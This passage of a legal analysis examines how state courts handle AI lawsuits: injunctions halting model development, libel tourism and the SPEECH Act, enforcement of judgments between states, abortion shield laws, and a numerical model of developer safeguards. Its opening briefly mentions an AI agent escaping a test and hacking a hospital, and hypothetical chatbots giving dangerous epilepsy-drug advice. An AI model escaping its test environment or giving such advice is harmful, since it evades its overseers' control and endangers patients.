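The third kind of order directly controls training or testing, and it is the hardest to justify. If the danger is bad advice to Floridians, the second kind of order would protect them just as well without deciding what people in Ohio may use. If the danger is that an agent escapes from a test and hacks a hospital in Tampa, only safer testing would help, because the agent could do that even if no one in Florida used OpenAI's products.

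Courts sometimes have to grant a remedy that also benefits people outside the lawsuit. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need, but it gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. A court can help the person who sued only by making the neighbour turn the music down, which helps the whole street. The ruling doesn't bind state courts, but the distinction is useful for state AI laws. A company can often change a chatbot's answers for users in one state, whereas reducing the risk that a model escapes during testing would generally protect people in other states too.

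Even then, a judge should order only the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. An order to cut test systems off from the internet would address the Hugging Face incident much more directly than an order to stop developing new models. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, and it resumed that training on 1 October.

### The interests of other states

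A halt ordered in Florida would affect people who have no vote there. An Ohio hospital might lose a better diagnostic tool, and a judge elected by Floridians would stop a California industry. In *Gore*, a case about punitive damages, the Court said that Alabama could insist on a particular disclosure policy within Alabama but could not impose it on other states. That principle is a good reason to limit injunctions too.

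California has a better claim to regulate OpenAI's testing because the company makes its decisions there. An order in California's suit would also have nationwide effects, but the state would be policing conduct within its borders. Courts there would still have to look closely at the nonprofits' case, because SpaceX, one of the defendants, is headquartered in Texas and has trained models in Tennessee.

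Even orders against companies that do harm within a state have usually been limited to that state. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove old lead paint, but only from homes in ten California cities and counties. The companies had sold lead paint elsewhere too.

States have also long been able to sue directly in the U.S. Supreme Court to stop harm that starts across a border. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia sued over fumes from Tennessee smelters that were killing its forests and crops, and the Court agreed that the smelters had to stop the damage. The Court could weigh both states' interests because it was not a court of either state. It now rarely accepts such cases, and in one about AI it would have to decide whether federal judge-made law applies.

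### The climate cases

Climate lawsuits are the closest comparison, because local governments use state tort law to sue over conduct around the world. In 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil for nuisance, trespass and other wrongs. They argue that the companies knowingly sold products that would warm the climate and misled the public about the danger. They want the companies to help pay for the local damage, but they don't ask the court to stop anyone from producing or burning oil.

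The companies reply that a large enough damages award would regulate emissions everywhere, which only federal law can do. In *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument and rejected New York's suit. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in May 2025, voting 5–2 to let Boulder's case go ahead. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal in *Suncor v. Boulder County*. It also asked whether it has jurisdiction, since no trial has taken place.

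An earlier pollution case, *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), shows a possible compromise. Vermont landowners sued over a paper mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act barred them from suing under Vermont's nuisance law but let them sue under New York's. If courts applied the same rule to AI development, a Georgian could still recover damages from a California developer, but California law would govern how carefully the developer had to train its model.

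The grounds for the decision in *Suncor* will matter as much as who wins. If the companies win because of the Clean Air Act, the ruling will mean little for AI, since Congress has passed no comparable law on AI development. If they win because the Constitution leaves harms that cross state lines to federal law, AI developers will cite the case at once. If the Court decides it has no jurisdiction, the Colorado ruling will stand for now.

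Even a broad win for the oil companies might not help the chatbot company much. Emissions from millions of sources mix in the atmosphere before they harm anyone in Boulder, so a court can hardly separate the effects of one company's sales in Colorado from those of everyone else's emissions in China. The woman in Georgia talked to one company's chatbot and has a record of the conversations, so her claim looks more like an ordinary product case. The oil case is a closer comparison for suits that seek to stop development because of what AI might do to the public at large.

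### Two courts and one model

Suppose Georgia's attorney general sues the chatbot company after the seizure, and a judge orders it to train its model never to tell anyone to stop taking epilepsy medicine. Meanwhile, a man in Oregon gets a rash after starting lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that can cause a life-threatening skin reaction. Doctors generally stop the drug at the first sign of a rash unless something else clearly caused it, but the chatbot tells him to keep taking it, and he nearly dies. Oregon's attorney general sues, and a judge there orders the company to train its model to tell users with such a rash to stop the drug at once.

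If each order covers only users in its own state, the company can obey both by giving the same model different instructions in each state or by filtering its answers differently. The judges could make this easier by specifying how the chatbot must behave and letting the company decide whether to retrain the model.

If both orders apply nationwide, the company can't obey both. When a user in Ohio reports a rash, any advice about stopping the drug will violate one of them. Leaving Georgia or Oregon won't help, because each order also covers users elsewhere. The earlier order doesn't automatically prevail, because Oregon took no part in the Georgia case, and courts generally don't let a judgment bind someone who had no chance to be heard.

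The company would probably begin by asking both judges to narrow their orders. Neither state is its home, and a court with jurisdiction over harm to Georgians has a weak basis for deciding what the chatbot may tell people in Ohio. The company could also argue that a judge shouldn't punish it for failing to do the impossible. If those arguments failed, it could appeal within each state. A federal judge probably couldn't block the orders, because a federal statute generally bars federal courts from halting state court proceedings. Only the U.S. Supreme Court can review both states' decisions, and only on questions of federal law, such as whether the orders violate due process.

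Better-written orders might also remove the conflict. A chatbot would protect both patients if it told users with a rash to contact a doctor or go to an emergency room immediately, and told other users not to stop their medicine on their own. It would still break both orders as written, so the judges would have to change them.

Damages awards wouldn't create this conflict. If juries in the two states had awarded damages to the two patients, the company could have paid both and looked for a safer answer to give everyone. Each verdict would have made one kind of mistake more expensive without requiring a particular fix.

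Orders to halt development don't contradict one another. If Florida required outside guardrails and Iowa required proof of alignment, OpenAI could satisfy both courts by doing both. But it would have to satisfy every court that had issued such an order, so the strictest judge would determine how fast development could proceed nationwide. Plaintiffs who want a halt need to win only once, so they have a strong reason to shop for a favorable court.

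Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September over a public agreement to slow AI development together, which the users call an illegal restraint on competition. If the users won, the companies might have to abandon the agreement. That need not conflict with a court-ordered halt in Florida, because a company that stops on a judge's order isn't agreeing with its competitors. Court orders would conflict if one required the companies to coordinate a slowdown and another forbade it.

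## Libel tourism, the SPEECH Act and judgments between states

A developer that loses a lawsuit in a distant state may hope that courts at home will refuse to make it pay. American writers have had that kind of protection against foreign libel judgments since 2010, when Congress passed the SPEECH Act to stop libel tourism, the practice of suing for libel in a country whose law favours plaintiffs, even if the dispute has little to do with that country.

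### Twenty-three copies of a book

In 2003, a Chicago publisher brought out *Funding Evil* by Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York author who writes about terrorism. She alleged that Khalid bin Mahfouz, a Saudi banker, and his family had given money to al-Qaeda, which he denied. The publisher didn't sell the book in Britain, but people there bought 23 copies online and could read one chapter on the ABC News website. Bin Mahfouz sued Ehrenfeld in London.

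English law gave him several advantages. Since an 1849 case, English courts had treated each copy that reached a reader as a separate libel, so 23 copies were enough to start a lawsuit. They also presumed that a damaging statement was false and left the writer to prove it true. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the statement is false, and a public figure must also show that the writer knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. In England, the loser also normally pays most of the winner's legal costs.

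Ehrenfeld did not defend the case, objecting to the expense and to answering for her book in a country with which she had no real connection. In December 2004, the court entered a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when the defendant doesn't appear. It later declared her statements false, awarded bin Mahfouz and his sons £10,000 each, and ordered her to apologize and to stop the book from reaching England and Wales.

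All of Ehrenfeld's money was in New York, so bin Mahfouz could collect only there. He never tried, but Ehrenfeld said the judgment still hurt her. She said publishers who used to accept her work now turned it down, and she had begun to write with English libel law in mind. She asked a federal court in New York to declare the judgment unenforceable. The appeals court asked bin Mahfouz to promise not to try to collect in the United States, and he refused.

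In *Ehrenfeld v. Bin Mahfouz* (2007), New York's highest court held that the state's courts had no power over Bin Mahfouz. Judge Ciparick reasoned that he had not done business in New York, because his lawyers' letters and the court papers they had delivered to Ehrenfeld's apartment all furthered his lawsuit in England. New York's statute on out-of-state defendants does not reach as far as the Constitution allows, but California's does. A federal appeals court had already found that California had power over two French civil rights groups that had won French orders requiring Yahoo to keep French users away from Nazi-related pages.

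New York's legislature responded within months with the Libel Terrorism Protection Act of 2008. The Act gave the state's courts power over people who win foreign libel judgments against New Yorkers, if the work appeared in New York and the writer has assets there or would have to act there to comply. It also let judges refuse to recognize such a judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as much as American law does. Several other states passed laws against enforcing foreign libel judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act*.

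### The tests in the SPEECH Act

Congress made refusal the rule for the whole country in the *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), better known as the SPEECH Act. No American court, state or federal, may enforce a foreign libel judgment unless it passes these tests:

- **Free speech.** The foreign law, as applied in that case, must have protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment and the law of the state where the plaintiff wants to collect. Failing that, the plaintiff must show that the writer would have lost under American law anyway.
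- **Jurisdiction.** The foreign court's power over the writer must meet the due process standards that bind American courts.
- **Online services.** If the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the judgment must be consistent with Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts.

The person trying to collect has the burden of proof on every test. A writer can object to the foreign court's jurisdiction even if she appeared there. She can move the case from state to federal court, whatever the sum, and normally recovers her legal fees if she wins on any of these tests.

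A writer can also sue first, as Ehrenfeld did, and ask for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable, though she then bears the burden of proof. This part of the Act might not have helped Ehrenfeld. It lets a writer serve papers on an opponent anywhere in the United States, but it doesn't clearly give American courts power over someone who has stayed in Saudi Arabia.

The first appellate decision on the Act, according to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2017), concerned Trout Point Lodge, a hotel in Nova Scotia. Doug Handshoe, a Mississippi blogger, linked the hotel and its two owners to a Louisiana politician who later pleaded guilty to bribery and theft. He also abused the owners in homophobic language. They sued him in Nova Scotia, he didn't appear, and the court awarded the hotel and its owners a total of $425,000 in damages. They then tried to collect in Mississippi.

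In *Trout Point Lodge, Limited v. Handshoe*, Judge Elrod (2013) ruled for the blogger, Handshoe. Canadian law presumes that defamatory statements are false, so it protected him less than American law would have. The hotel therefore had to show that he would have lost in Mississippi too. It pointed out that his absence counted as admitting its allegations under Nova Scotia's rules, but a Mississippi court accepts only specific factual allegations in this way. The hotel had not specified which statements were false, had complained about insults and opinions, and had offered few facts to contradict what Handshoe wrote.

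The Act protects American companies as well as American authors. If an Australian won a libel judgment in Sydney over ChatGPT's output and tried to enforce it in California, OpenAI could rely on the Act. The Act's definition of defamation includes "similar" claims that speech caused emotional distress, so OpenAI might also invoke it against a Canadian family that had won damages at home for distress caused by a chatbot's messages. A judge would probably treat that as an ordinary injury case and apply California's usual rules on foreign judgments, which favour enforcement.

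### England's own remedy

England also made its courts less attractive to foreign plaintiffs. Under section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013, in force since January 2014, an English court can hear a libel case against a defendant based outside the United Kingdom only if, of all the places where the statement appeared, England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue. Until Brexit took full effect, the section also exempted defendants in the European Union and a few neighbouring countries. The Act's official notes give the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, where the case would normally belong in Australia. Another section requires every plaintiff to show serious harm to their reputation. Under these rules, Bin Mahfouz's case over 23 copies would very probably have failed.

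Even a claimant who lives in England can fail this test. Craig Wright, an Australian living in Surrey who said he had invented Bitcoin, sued the American-born investor Roger Ver in London for calling him a fraud online. In *Wright v. Ver* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the case did not belong in England, because the statements had more readers in the United States and Wright had not shown that England was clearly the better place.

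There is little data on how much section 9 changed, and no public count of foreign claims before and after the Act seems to exist. When the Ministry of Justice proposed the reform in 2011, it admitted that its research had not found many foreign litigants in the High Court's libel cases of 2009. It relied instead on campaigners' reports that wealthy foreigners used the threat of a lawsuit to silence critics. Libel claims at the Royal Courts of Justice in London numbered almost 300 in 2009, about 140 in 2013 and more than 300 in 2019, but these totals don't show where the parties lived.

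Threats probably matter more than lawsuits, and they are even harder to count. In 2020, the Foreign Policy Centre, a London think tank, published a survey of 63 journalists in 41 countries who investigate corruption. The United Kingdom was the most common source of legal threats from abroad, with almost as many as the European Union and the United States combined. The survey was small and had no earlier figure for comparison, so the threats may still have become rarer. Section 9 also doesn't help writers based in Britain, such as the British journalist Catherine Belton, whom the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich sued in London in 2021. That case ended in a settlement.

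### New Hampshire's long deadline

American plaintiffs can do something similar without leaving the country. Kathy Keeton, the New Yorker who sued *Hustler* in New Hampshire, first sued in Ohio, where the magazine's publisher was incorporated. An Ohio court threw out her libel claim because she had sued too late, but New Hampshire still allowed it. Her main link to New Hampshire was that a magazine she helped produce, which printed her name, was sold there.

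The Supreme Court let Kathy Keeton sue *Hustler* for libel in New Hampshire because the magazine sold between 10,000 and 15,000 copies a month there. She could seek damages for copies sold in every state, even though almost all the harm had happened elsewhere. She had chosen New Hampshire for its long filing deadline, and the Court saw nothing improper in that, likening it to "the litigation strategy of countless plaintiffs". Section 9 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 would probably have barred a similar suit in England against a foreign publisher.

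A New York court could have refused to enforce bin Mahfouz's English judgment, but Ohio's courts would have had to enforce a New Hampshire judgment in Keeton, even on a claim they had already dismissed as too late. New Hampshire has since cut its deadline for libel suits to three years.

Mark Walters and Robert Starbuck chose more conventional forums for their libel suits against AI developers than Keeton did for hers. Walters sued in his home state and Starbuck in the defendant's.

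### How far AI lawsuits resemble libel tourism

Libel tourism worked because plaintiffs could sue in a court that had weak links to the dispute and whose law conflicted with the values of the writer's own country. But the writer's money was at home, where courts could refuse to enforce the judgment. In 2010, Congress passed the SPEECH Act, which required US courts to refuse such judgments.

AI plaintiffs have mostly sued where the harm happened or where the company is based, and few have chosen courts with weak links to their cases. Due process already limits state courts the way the SPEECH Act's jurisdiction test limits foreign courts. The plaintiff most like a libel tourist is a man in Alabama who could sue a chatbot company in Georgia over events in Alabama, just because the company had registered in Georgia.

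Clashes of values are also milder between states. The First Amendment binds every state court, and a company that loses a libel case in Georgia can ask the U.S. Supreme Court to correct a violation of it, which Ehrenfeld could not do after losing in London. States do disagree about fault and damages, but the law in California, where most large developers are based, often favors plaintiffs more than the law of the plaintiffs' home states does. Darian DeCruise went from Georgia to California to sue OpenAI in its home state, while bin Mahfouz sued Ehrenfeld far from her home.

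Some state AI laws reflect deeper disagreements. xAI considered Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination an attempt to impose the state's political views, and a judge in Texas might have agreed. If Colorado had won penalties under that law and tried to collect them in Texas, the dispute would have been more like Ehrenfeld's.

A developer's money is also easier to find than Ehrenfeld's was. The chatbot company has no office in Georgia, but it has subscribers there, and a bank or app store that does business in Georgia may owe it money that a winning plaintiff can claim. To collect a large award, she would probably still have to go to California.

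### Why a Georgia verdict counts in California

Suppose a Georgia jury blamed the company for most of the harm and awarded the woman in the epilepsy case $400,000. She could apply to a California court clerk, who would enter a California judgment for the same sum. The company would have 30 days to object. It could not argue that the jury was wrong, or that a California jury would have decided differently. If she had won in federal court, she could register the judgment with a federal court in California instead.

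She could do this because of full faith and credit, the duty of each state under Article IV of the Constitution to honour the "public Acts, Records, and judicial Proceedings" of the others. A federal statute dating from 1790 requires courts nationwide to give a state's judgment the same effect it has at home. The duty to honour another state's statutes is much weaker. A Georgia court can often decline to apply California law under its own choice-of-law rules, but it cannot refuse to enforce a California judgment because it dislikes the law behind it.

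*Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908) shows how strictly states must enforce each other's judgments. Two men in Mississippi had gambled on the price of cotton, which was a crime there, and an arbitrator decided that one owed the other money. The winner sued in Mississippi but withdrew when the illegality became an issue. He later sued his opponent in Missouri, while the man was visiting. The Missouri judge excluded the evidence of the illegal bet and gave the winner a judgment, which he took back to Mississippi. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Mississippi had to enforce it, even though the Missouri court had misunderstood Mississippi law.

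The rule still applies to gambling. A Texas court had barred a Nevada company from collecting on a Nevada judgment for a gambling debt, because such debts offended Texas public policy. In *GNLV Corp. v. Jackson* (1987), Justice Thomas of the Texas appeals court in Waco wrote that public policy alone is never enough reason to refuse another state's judgment.

The company can object that the first court had no power over it, but only if no court has already decided that question. In *Baldwin v. Iowa State Traveling Men's Association* (1931), a defendant appeared in a Missouri court only to dispute the court's jurisdiction, and lost. The Supreme Court did not let it raise the issue again in Iowa. Likewise, if the chatbot company disputed jurisdiction in Georgia and lost, it could not raise the issue again in California. It could instead ignore the Georgia lawsuit and dispute jurisdiction in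 California, but if it lost there, it would owe the whole judgment without having defended itself. Under the SPEECH Act, by contrast, Ehrenfeld could have appeared in London and still disputed the English court's jurisdiction in New York.

### Orders that follow a company home

Full faith and credit covers court orders that require or forbid conduct, but in a more limited way than it covers money judgments. Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineer, settled a dispute with the company in Michigan, and a judge there ordered him not to testify against it. Two brothers in Missouri then sued General Motors over their mother's death in a burning Chevrolet Blazer and wanted his testimony.

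In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a state can't use a "roving" public policy exception to ignore another state's judgment. But it allowed Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors employee, to testify in a Missouri lawsuit against the company despite a Michigan injunction. Michigan could settle his dispute with General Motors, but it couldn't control the evidence in a case brought by people who weren't part of that dispute. The Court added that each state uses its own methods to enforce judgments from other states.

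Florida has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. If a Florida judge granted it in a final judgment, OpenAI could not relitigate the dispute with Florida in California. But if Florida asked California's courts to enforce the order, they would decide how to do so, and they might hesitate to supervise a San Francisco laboratory for another state. Florida would probably rely on its own measures, such as fines or a ban on OpenAI's business in Florida. A temporary order would carry less weight in California, because the duty to honor other states' judgments mainly concerns final ones.

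### Penalties that a state wins for itself

States don't have to enforce one another's criminal punishments, and the same can be true of some civil judgments. The main case is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Attrill, a director of a New York company, had signed a false statement about its capital. New York law therefore made him personally liable for its debts, and Huntington, who had lent the company money, won a judgment against him. Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they thought the New York law was penal.

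The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the law's purpose was to punish "an offense against the public justice of the State" or to give a private remedy to someone injured by the wrong. New York's law was harsh on directors, but it compensated a creditor for a loss, so Maryland had to enforce the judgment.

By this test, a civil penalty that an attorney general wins looks penal, because the money goes to the state and nobody has to prove an injury. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect $15,000 in penalties it had won from a New Orleans insurer that had failed to file reports. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), Nevada's highest court relied on *Huntington* in refusing to enforce a California judgment that punished a company for an illegal billboard.

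Still, the boundary is uncertain. Alicia Bannon of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, notes that few precedents define a penal judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White* (1935) that states must enforce one another's tax judgments, although taxes, like penalties, go to the government. States also try to collect penalties in other states. Washington State sued in Dallas to collect civil penalties from Ralph Williams, whom its courts had found liable under its consumer protection law. According to *Washington v. Williams* (1979), the trial judge ruled for Washington, but an appeals court refused to enforce the judgment on the separate ground that it was not final.

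A single lawsuit can produce several kinds of judgment:

| What the court awards | Whether other states must enforce it |
|---|---|
| Compensation for an injured user | Yes |
| A minimum of $1,000 per violation, paid to an injured user | Almost certainly |
| Punitive damages paid to the user | Almost certainly |
| The three quarters of some punitive awards that Georgia keeps | Unsettled |
| Refunds that an attorney general wins for customers | Probably |
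| Civil penalties paid to a state | Probably not |
| An order to change the company's conduct | In principle, but the issuing state may have to enforce it largely by itself |

The exception therefore gives little protection to a developer that loses to an injured user, even if the user sued under a chatbot law. It could protect developers much more against attorneys general. Florida's penalties could in theory run into billions of dollars, and if OpenAI kept too little money in Florida to pay them, California's courts could probably refuse to help collect them. The courts could also choose to help, since the exception removes only their duty to do so, and California is itself suing OpenAI.

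### Abortion shield laws

Deep disagreement over abortion has led some states to look for ways around the duty. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some states banned it and others passed shield laws, which protect doctors and patients from legal action by states with bans. At least eight states had such laws in late 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Some of these laws cover doctors who prescribe abortion pills by video or online form and mail them to patients in states with bans.

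Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. She didn't respond, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay at least $100,000 and to stop prescribing such pills to Texans. Texas then sent the judgment to the clerk of Ulster County, New York, where she practises. The clerk, Taylor Bruck, refused to file it. New York's shield law forbids state and local employees to use public resources to help impose liability for health care that is legal in New York. Texas asked again in July, and the clerk's office refused again.

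Texas sued the clerk in a New York court and lost in October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*, Justice David Gandin held that the shield law covered county clerks and that Bruck had applied it correctly. He didn't decide whether the law violates the Constitution, because Texas had raised full faith and credit in its briefs but not in its petition. Both sides appealed, and the appeals were still pending in April 2026.

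The Texas appeal may now depend on an election. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, will review all the lawsuits left by Ken Paxton, who sued Carpenter.

If a court reaches the constitutional question, the answer will probably depend on *Huntington*. Texas sued as a state, over licensing and abortion rules, and did not seek compensation for the patient. The Wake Forest Law Review's *Interjurisdictional Abortion Wars* (2026) argues that Texas cannot force a New York court to enforce the judgment. However, SCOCAblog's *A federal rule change could moot interstate battles over mifepristone* predicts that shield laws will work against criminal charges but may fail against civil judgments, especially those of federal courts.

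Private lawsuits are a harder test for shield laws. A 2021 Texas law lets almost anyone, injured or not, sue a person who performs or assists an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000. California responded by forbidding its courts to enforce the resulting judgments. Zambrano, Mastrodimos and Valente, in *The Full Faith and Credit Clause and the Puzzle of Abortion Laws*, think this ban is probably constitutional, because an award to someone who wasn't injured may really be a punishment. But they think the argument for refusing to hear the Texas claims in the first place is stronger.

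New York went further and allows clawback suits. A provider who has had to pay another state's judgment over protected care can sue the person who won it to recover the money, plus punitive damages in some cases.

In September 2026, three states with bans, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. Their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* relies on full faith and credit, the dormant Commerce Clause and the equality of the states, and calls the laws "swords disguised as shields". In their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), New York, Massachusetts and California reply that other courts can hear these claims, that the states with bans lack standing, and that the claims fail anyway. The justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

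Critics worry that the practice will spread to other subjects. The Heritage Foundation's *Abortion “Shield” Laws Undermine Interstate Comity and Medical Practice* warns that retaliation between states may do harm far beyond abortion. The foundation opposes abortion, but people who support it could share this worry. Texas could copy New York's law to protect companies that have moved to Texas, and forbid its clerks to file New York judgments against X or xAI. Texas probably wouldn't need a new law to refuse a judgment for a civil penalty under New York's RAISE Act, because it could already do so under *Huntington*.

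If a New York user had won the judgment as compensation, the Texas law should fail. In *Kenney v. Supreme Lodge* (1920), a father had won damages in Alabama for his son's death. Illinois had closed its courts to lawsuits over deaths in other states, and its judges applied that ban to his judgment too. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot escape its duty to enforce other states' judgments by taking away its courts' power to hear such cases. A ban on using clerks' time would have much the same effect as taking away that power.

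A clawback for AI developers would face the jurisdictional problem that defeated Ehrenfeld. If Wyoming let its developers recover what they had paid under other states' judgments, and one of them sued the woman in Georgia, Wyoming's courts would have no power over her because she had never dealt with Wyoming.

### A SPEECH Act for the states

Some developers might want Congress to protect them from other states' courts as the SPEECH Act protects Ehrenfeld from foreign ones. The Act doesn't cover state courts, since it defines a foreign court as one "of a foreign country". Congress would have to write an exception to the 1790 statute, specify which judgments it covers, and set a standard those judgments must meet.

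Choosing the standard is the difficult part. The First Amendment supplies most of it in the SPEECH Act, but no national law sets how careful an AI developer must be. A due process test would add little, because state courts already have to provide due process. Congress could use the law of the state where the winner wants to collect, so that a California court would enforce a Georgia verdict only if the plaintiff would also have won in California. That would reverse *Fauntleroy* for AI cases. It would do little for companies in California, where the woman with epilepsy would often have won at least as much, but it would help companies whose offices and money are in states with lenient laws and give others a reason to move there.

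Congress's power to pass such a law is doubtful. The Constitution lets Congress prescribe "by general Laws" how states must prove their judgments and "the Effect thereof". Congress has used this power mainly to strengthen the duty, for example by requiring states to respect one another's custody and child support orders. It tried to weaken the duty in the Defense of Marriage Act (1996), which let states ignore same-sex marriages from other states and court rulings based on them. The Supreme Court never decided whether Congress could do that, and Congress repealed the provision in 2022. In *Thomas v. Washington Gas Light* (1980), four justices wrote that Congress can clearly increase the credit that states owe one another, but that its power to reduce that credit is open to question. A law covering only AI judgments might also fail to qualify as a "general" law.

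Congress has safer ways to reach a similar result. It could let developers move more cases to federal court. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 did this for large class actions, even those filed in the company's home state, and a similar rule for AI injuries would take away the main advantage of suing in a California state court. But the federal judge would still apply state law, and a judgment against the company would still be enforceable in every state. Alternatively, Congress could set a federal ceiling on the duty of care. A state verdict that held a developer to a higher standard could then be reversed on appeal, before the winner tried to collect in another state.

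## How the choice of court and law changes a developer's reasons to be careful

A developer decides how careful to be before any injury or court judgment. Under the usual theory of products liability, which *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) applies to AI, companies that expect to pay for harm take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. The rules on where people can sue and whose law applies change how much a developer expects to pay, so they can change how safe its product is. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this happens.

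### Four safeguards and one liability share

Suppose the chatbot company in the epilepsy case has four options before it releases a new model. The table gives the cost of each safeguard and the expected harm to users that remains, in millions of dollars.

| Safeguard | Cost | Remaining harm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Strong | 30 | 25 | 55 |
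| Extreme | 60 | 5 | 65 |

The strong safeguard is best for society. The extreme one prevents another $20 million of harm but costs $30 million more.

The company pays the whole cost of the safeguard but usually pays for only some of the harm. Its liability share is the fraction of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for. The share is usually below 1 because many injured people never sue, some can't prove what caused the injury, and the law reduces what others recover. If a jury found the Georgia woman half responsible, for example, the share would be a half under California law and zero under Georgia law. The share can rise above 1 if a court adds punitive damages.

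A company that cares only about money chooses the option with the lowest value of:

safeguard cost + (liability share × remaining harm)

With these numbers, the company takes no precautions if its share is below 0.25. It chooses the basic safeguard between 0.25 and about 0.57, the strong one between 0.57 and 1.5, and the extreme one above 1.5. Any share between 0.57 and 1.5 leads to the best result, so the courts don't need to make the company pay for exactly the harm it causes.

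### Whose law sets the share

Now suppose half the users live in a strict state, where the share is 1, and half in a lax state, where it is 0.2. The company offers everyone the same model. The next table shows what each option would cost the company under four legal rules, with the cheapest in the last column.

| Law that applies | Average share | None | Basic | Strong | Extreme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
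| Law of the place of injury | 0.6 | 60 | 46 | 45 | 63 | Strong |
| Law of the developer's home state, if lax | 0.2 | 20 | 22 | 35 | 61 | None |
| Strict state's law for every plaintiff | 1 | 100 | 70 | 55 | 65 | Strong |
| A court that doubles damages for every plaintiff | 2 | 200 | 130 | 80 | 70 | Extreme |

If courts apply the law of the place of injury, the company chooses the strong safeguard because it costs $45 million in total, compared with $46 million for the alternative. Users in the lax state get the same protection, although their own state's law would have given the company no reason to provide it.

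The margin is narrow, however. If slightly less than 47% of the users lived in the strict state, the company would choose the basic safeguard. Even a strict state with 12% of the users, roughly California's share of the US population, would move the company from no safeguard to the basic one and cut harm from $100 million to $60 million.

The company does best under the law of a lax home state. It takes no precautions and expects to pay $20 million instead of $45 million, so getting that law applied to every user is worth up to $25 million to it. Klerman (2012), in *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, warns that if injured people had to sue in the manufacturer's home state, manufacturers would move to states with lenient law, and states might weaken their law to attract them. Buyers couldn't prevent this by choosing other products, because few of them know where a company is based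 or what the law is there.

The risk that forum shopping will make developers less careful is limited for now, because most large AI developers are based in California, whose law is comparatively strict. A forum-selection clause probably wouldn't change which law governs compensation for a physical injury, but it could reduce the share of the losses the company pays by keeping some people from suing.

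If every plaintiff obtains the strict state's law, the company pays $10 million more than it would under the law of the place of injury, but it chooses the strong safeguard either way. In this case, forum shopping moves money from the company to injured people without making anyone safer.

If every plaintiff can reach a court that doubles damages, the company chooses the extreme safeguard. The total cost to society rises from $55 million to $65 million, so the company is too careful. This requires a very high average share, though. If only the strict state's residents received double damages and the lax state's share stayed at 0.2, the average would be 1.1, and the company would choose the strong safeguard. Also, most people injured outside a generous state can't sue there unless the company is based there.

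The calculation doesn't account for customers who leave. If each injury also cost the company business worth a tenth of the harm, even the lax home state's law would lead it to choose the basic safeguard. But Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that people who aren't customers have no such influence. For example, a shooting victim who isn't a customer can't cancel a subscription to the chatbot that the shooter used to plan the attack.

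### Safeguards that stop at the state line

So far, the company has had to choose one safeguard for everyone. Now suppose it can choose a different one for each state's users, and that protecting half the users costs half as much.

In the strict state, the strong safeguard then costs $15 million and leaves $12.5 million of harm, all of which the company pays for. The $27.5 million total is the lowest of any option there. In the lax state, the company would pay $10 million with no safeguard and $11 million with the basic one, so it uses no safeguard and leaves $50 million of harm. Total harm rises from $25 million to $62.5 million, and all of the increase falls on residents of the lax state.

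The company's bill falls from $45 million to $37.5 million, so it will treat the two groups differently if that costs less than $7.5 million. Product-level measures cost almost nothing to limit to one state, so a strict law requiring them protects only that state's residents. Limiting a model-level measure to one state would require a second model, and if that cost more than $7.5 million, the company would give everyone the safer model.

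A developer can sometimes provide the same protection either by filtering a model's answers in one state or by retraining the model. After a Georgia verdict, a filter for users in Georgia might be cheaper than retraining, but it would not protect users in Ohio. Lawsuits let the company choose between the two. A state rule on training would remove that choice but would also be more open to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

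### Why states might choose the wrong share

The law a state chooses can affect people elsewhere, so its legislators may choose it for poor reasons. Scholars disagree about whether the resulting law is likely to be too strict or too lenient.

Klerman describes a reason for states to be too lenient. Manufacturers design products for the whole country, so one state could abolish products liability without making its residents' products less safe. If prices in that state fell as a result, its residents would gain at other states' expense. Suppose the company had users in fifty states of equal size, all with a share of 1. If twenty-six states cut their share to 0.2, the company would still choose the strong safeguard. If a twenty-seventh did the same, the company would switch to the basic safeguard for everyone.

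He thinks such a race is unlikely, partly because manufacturers often don't adjust their prices state by state. When prices are the same everywhere, a state that abolished liability would give up its residents' compensation and get little in return.

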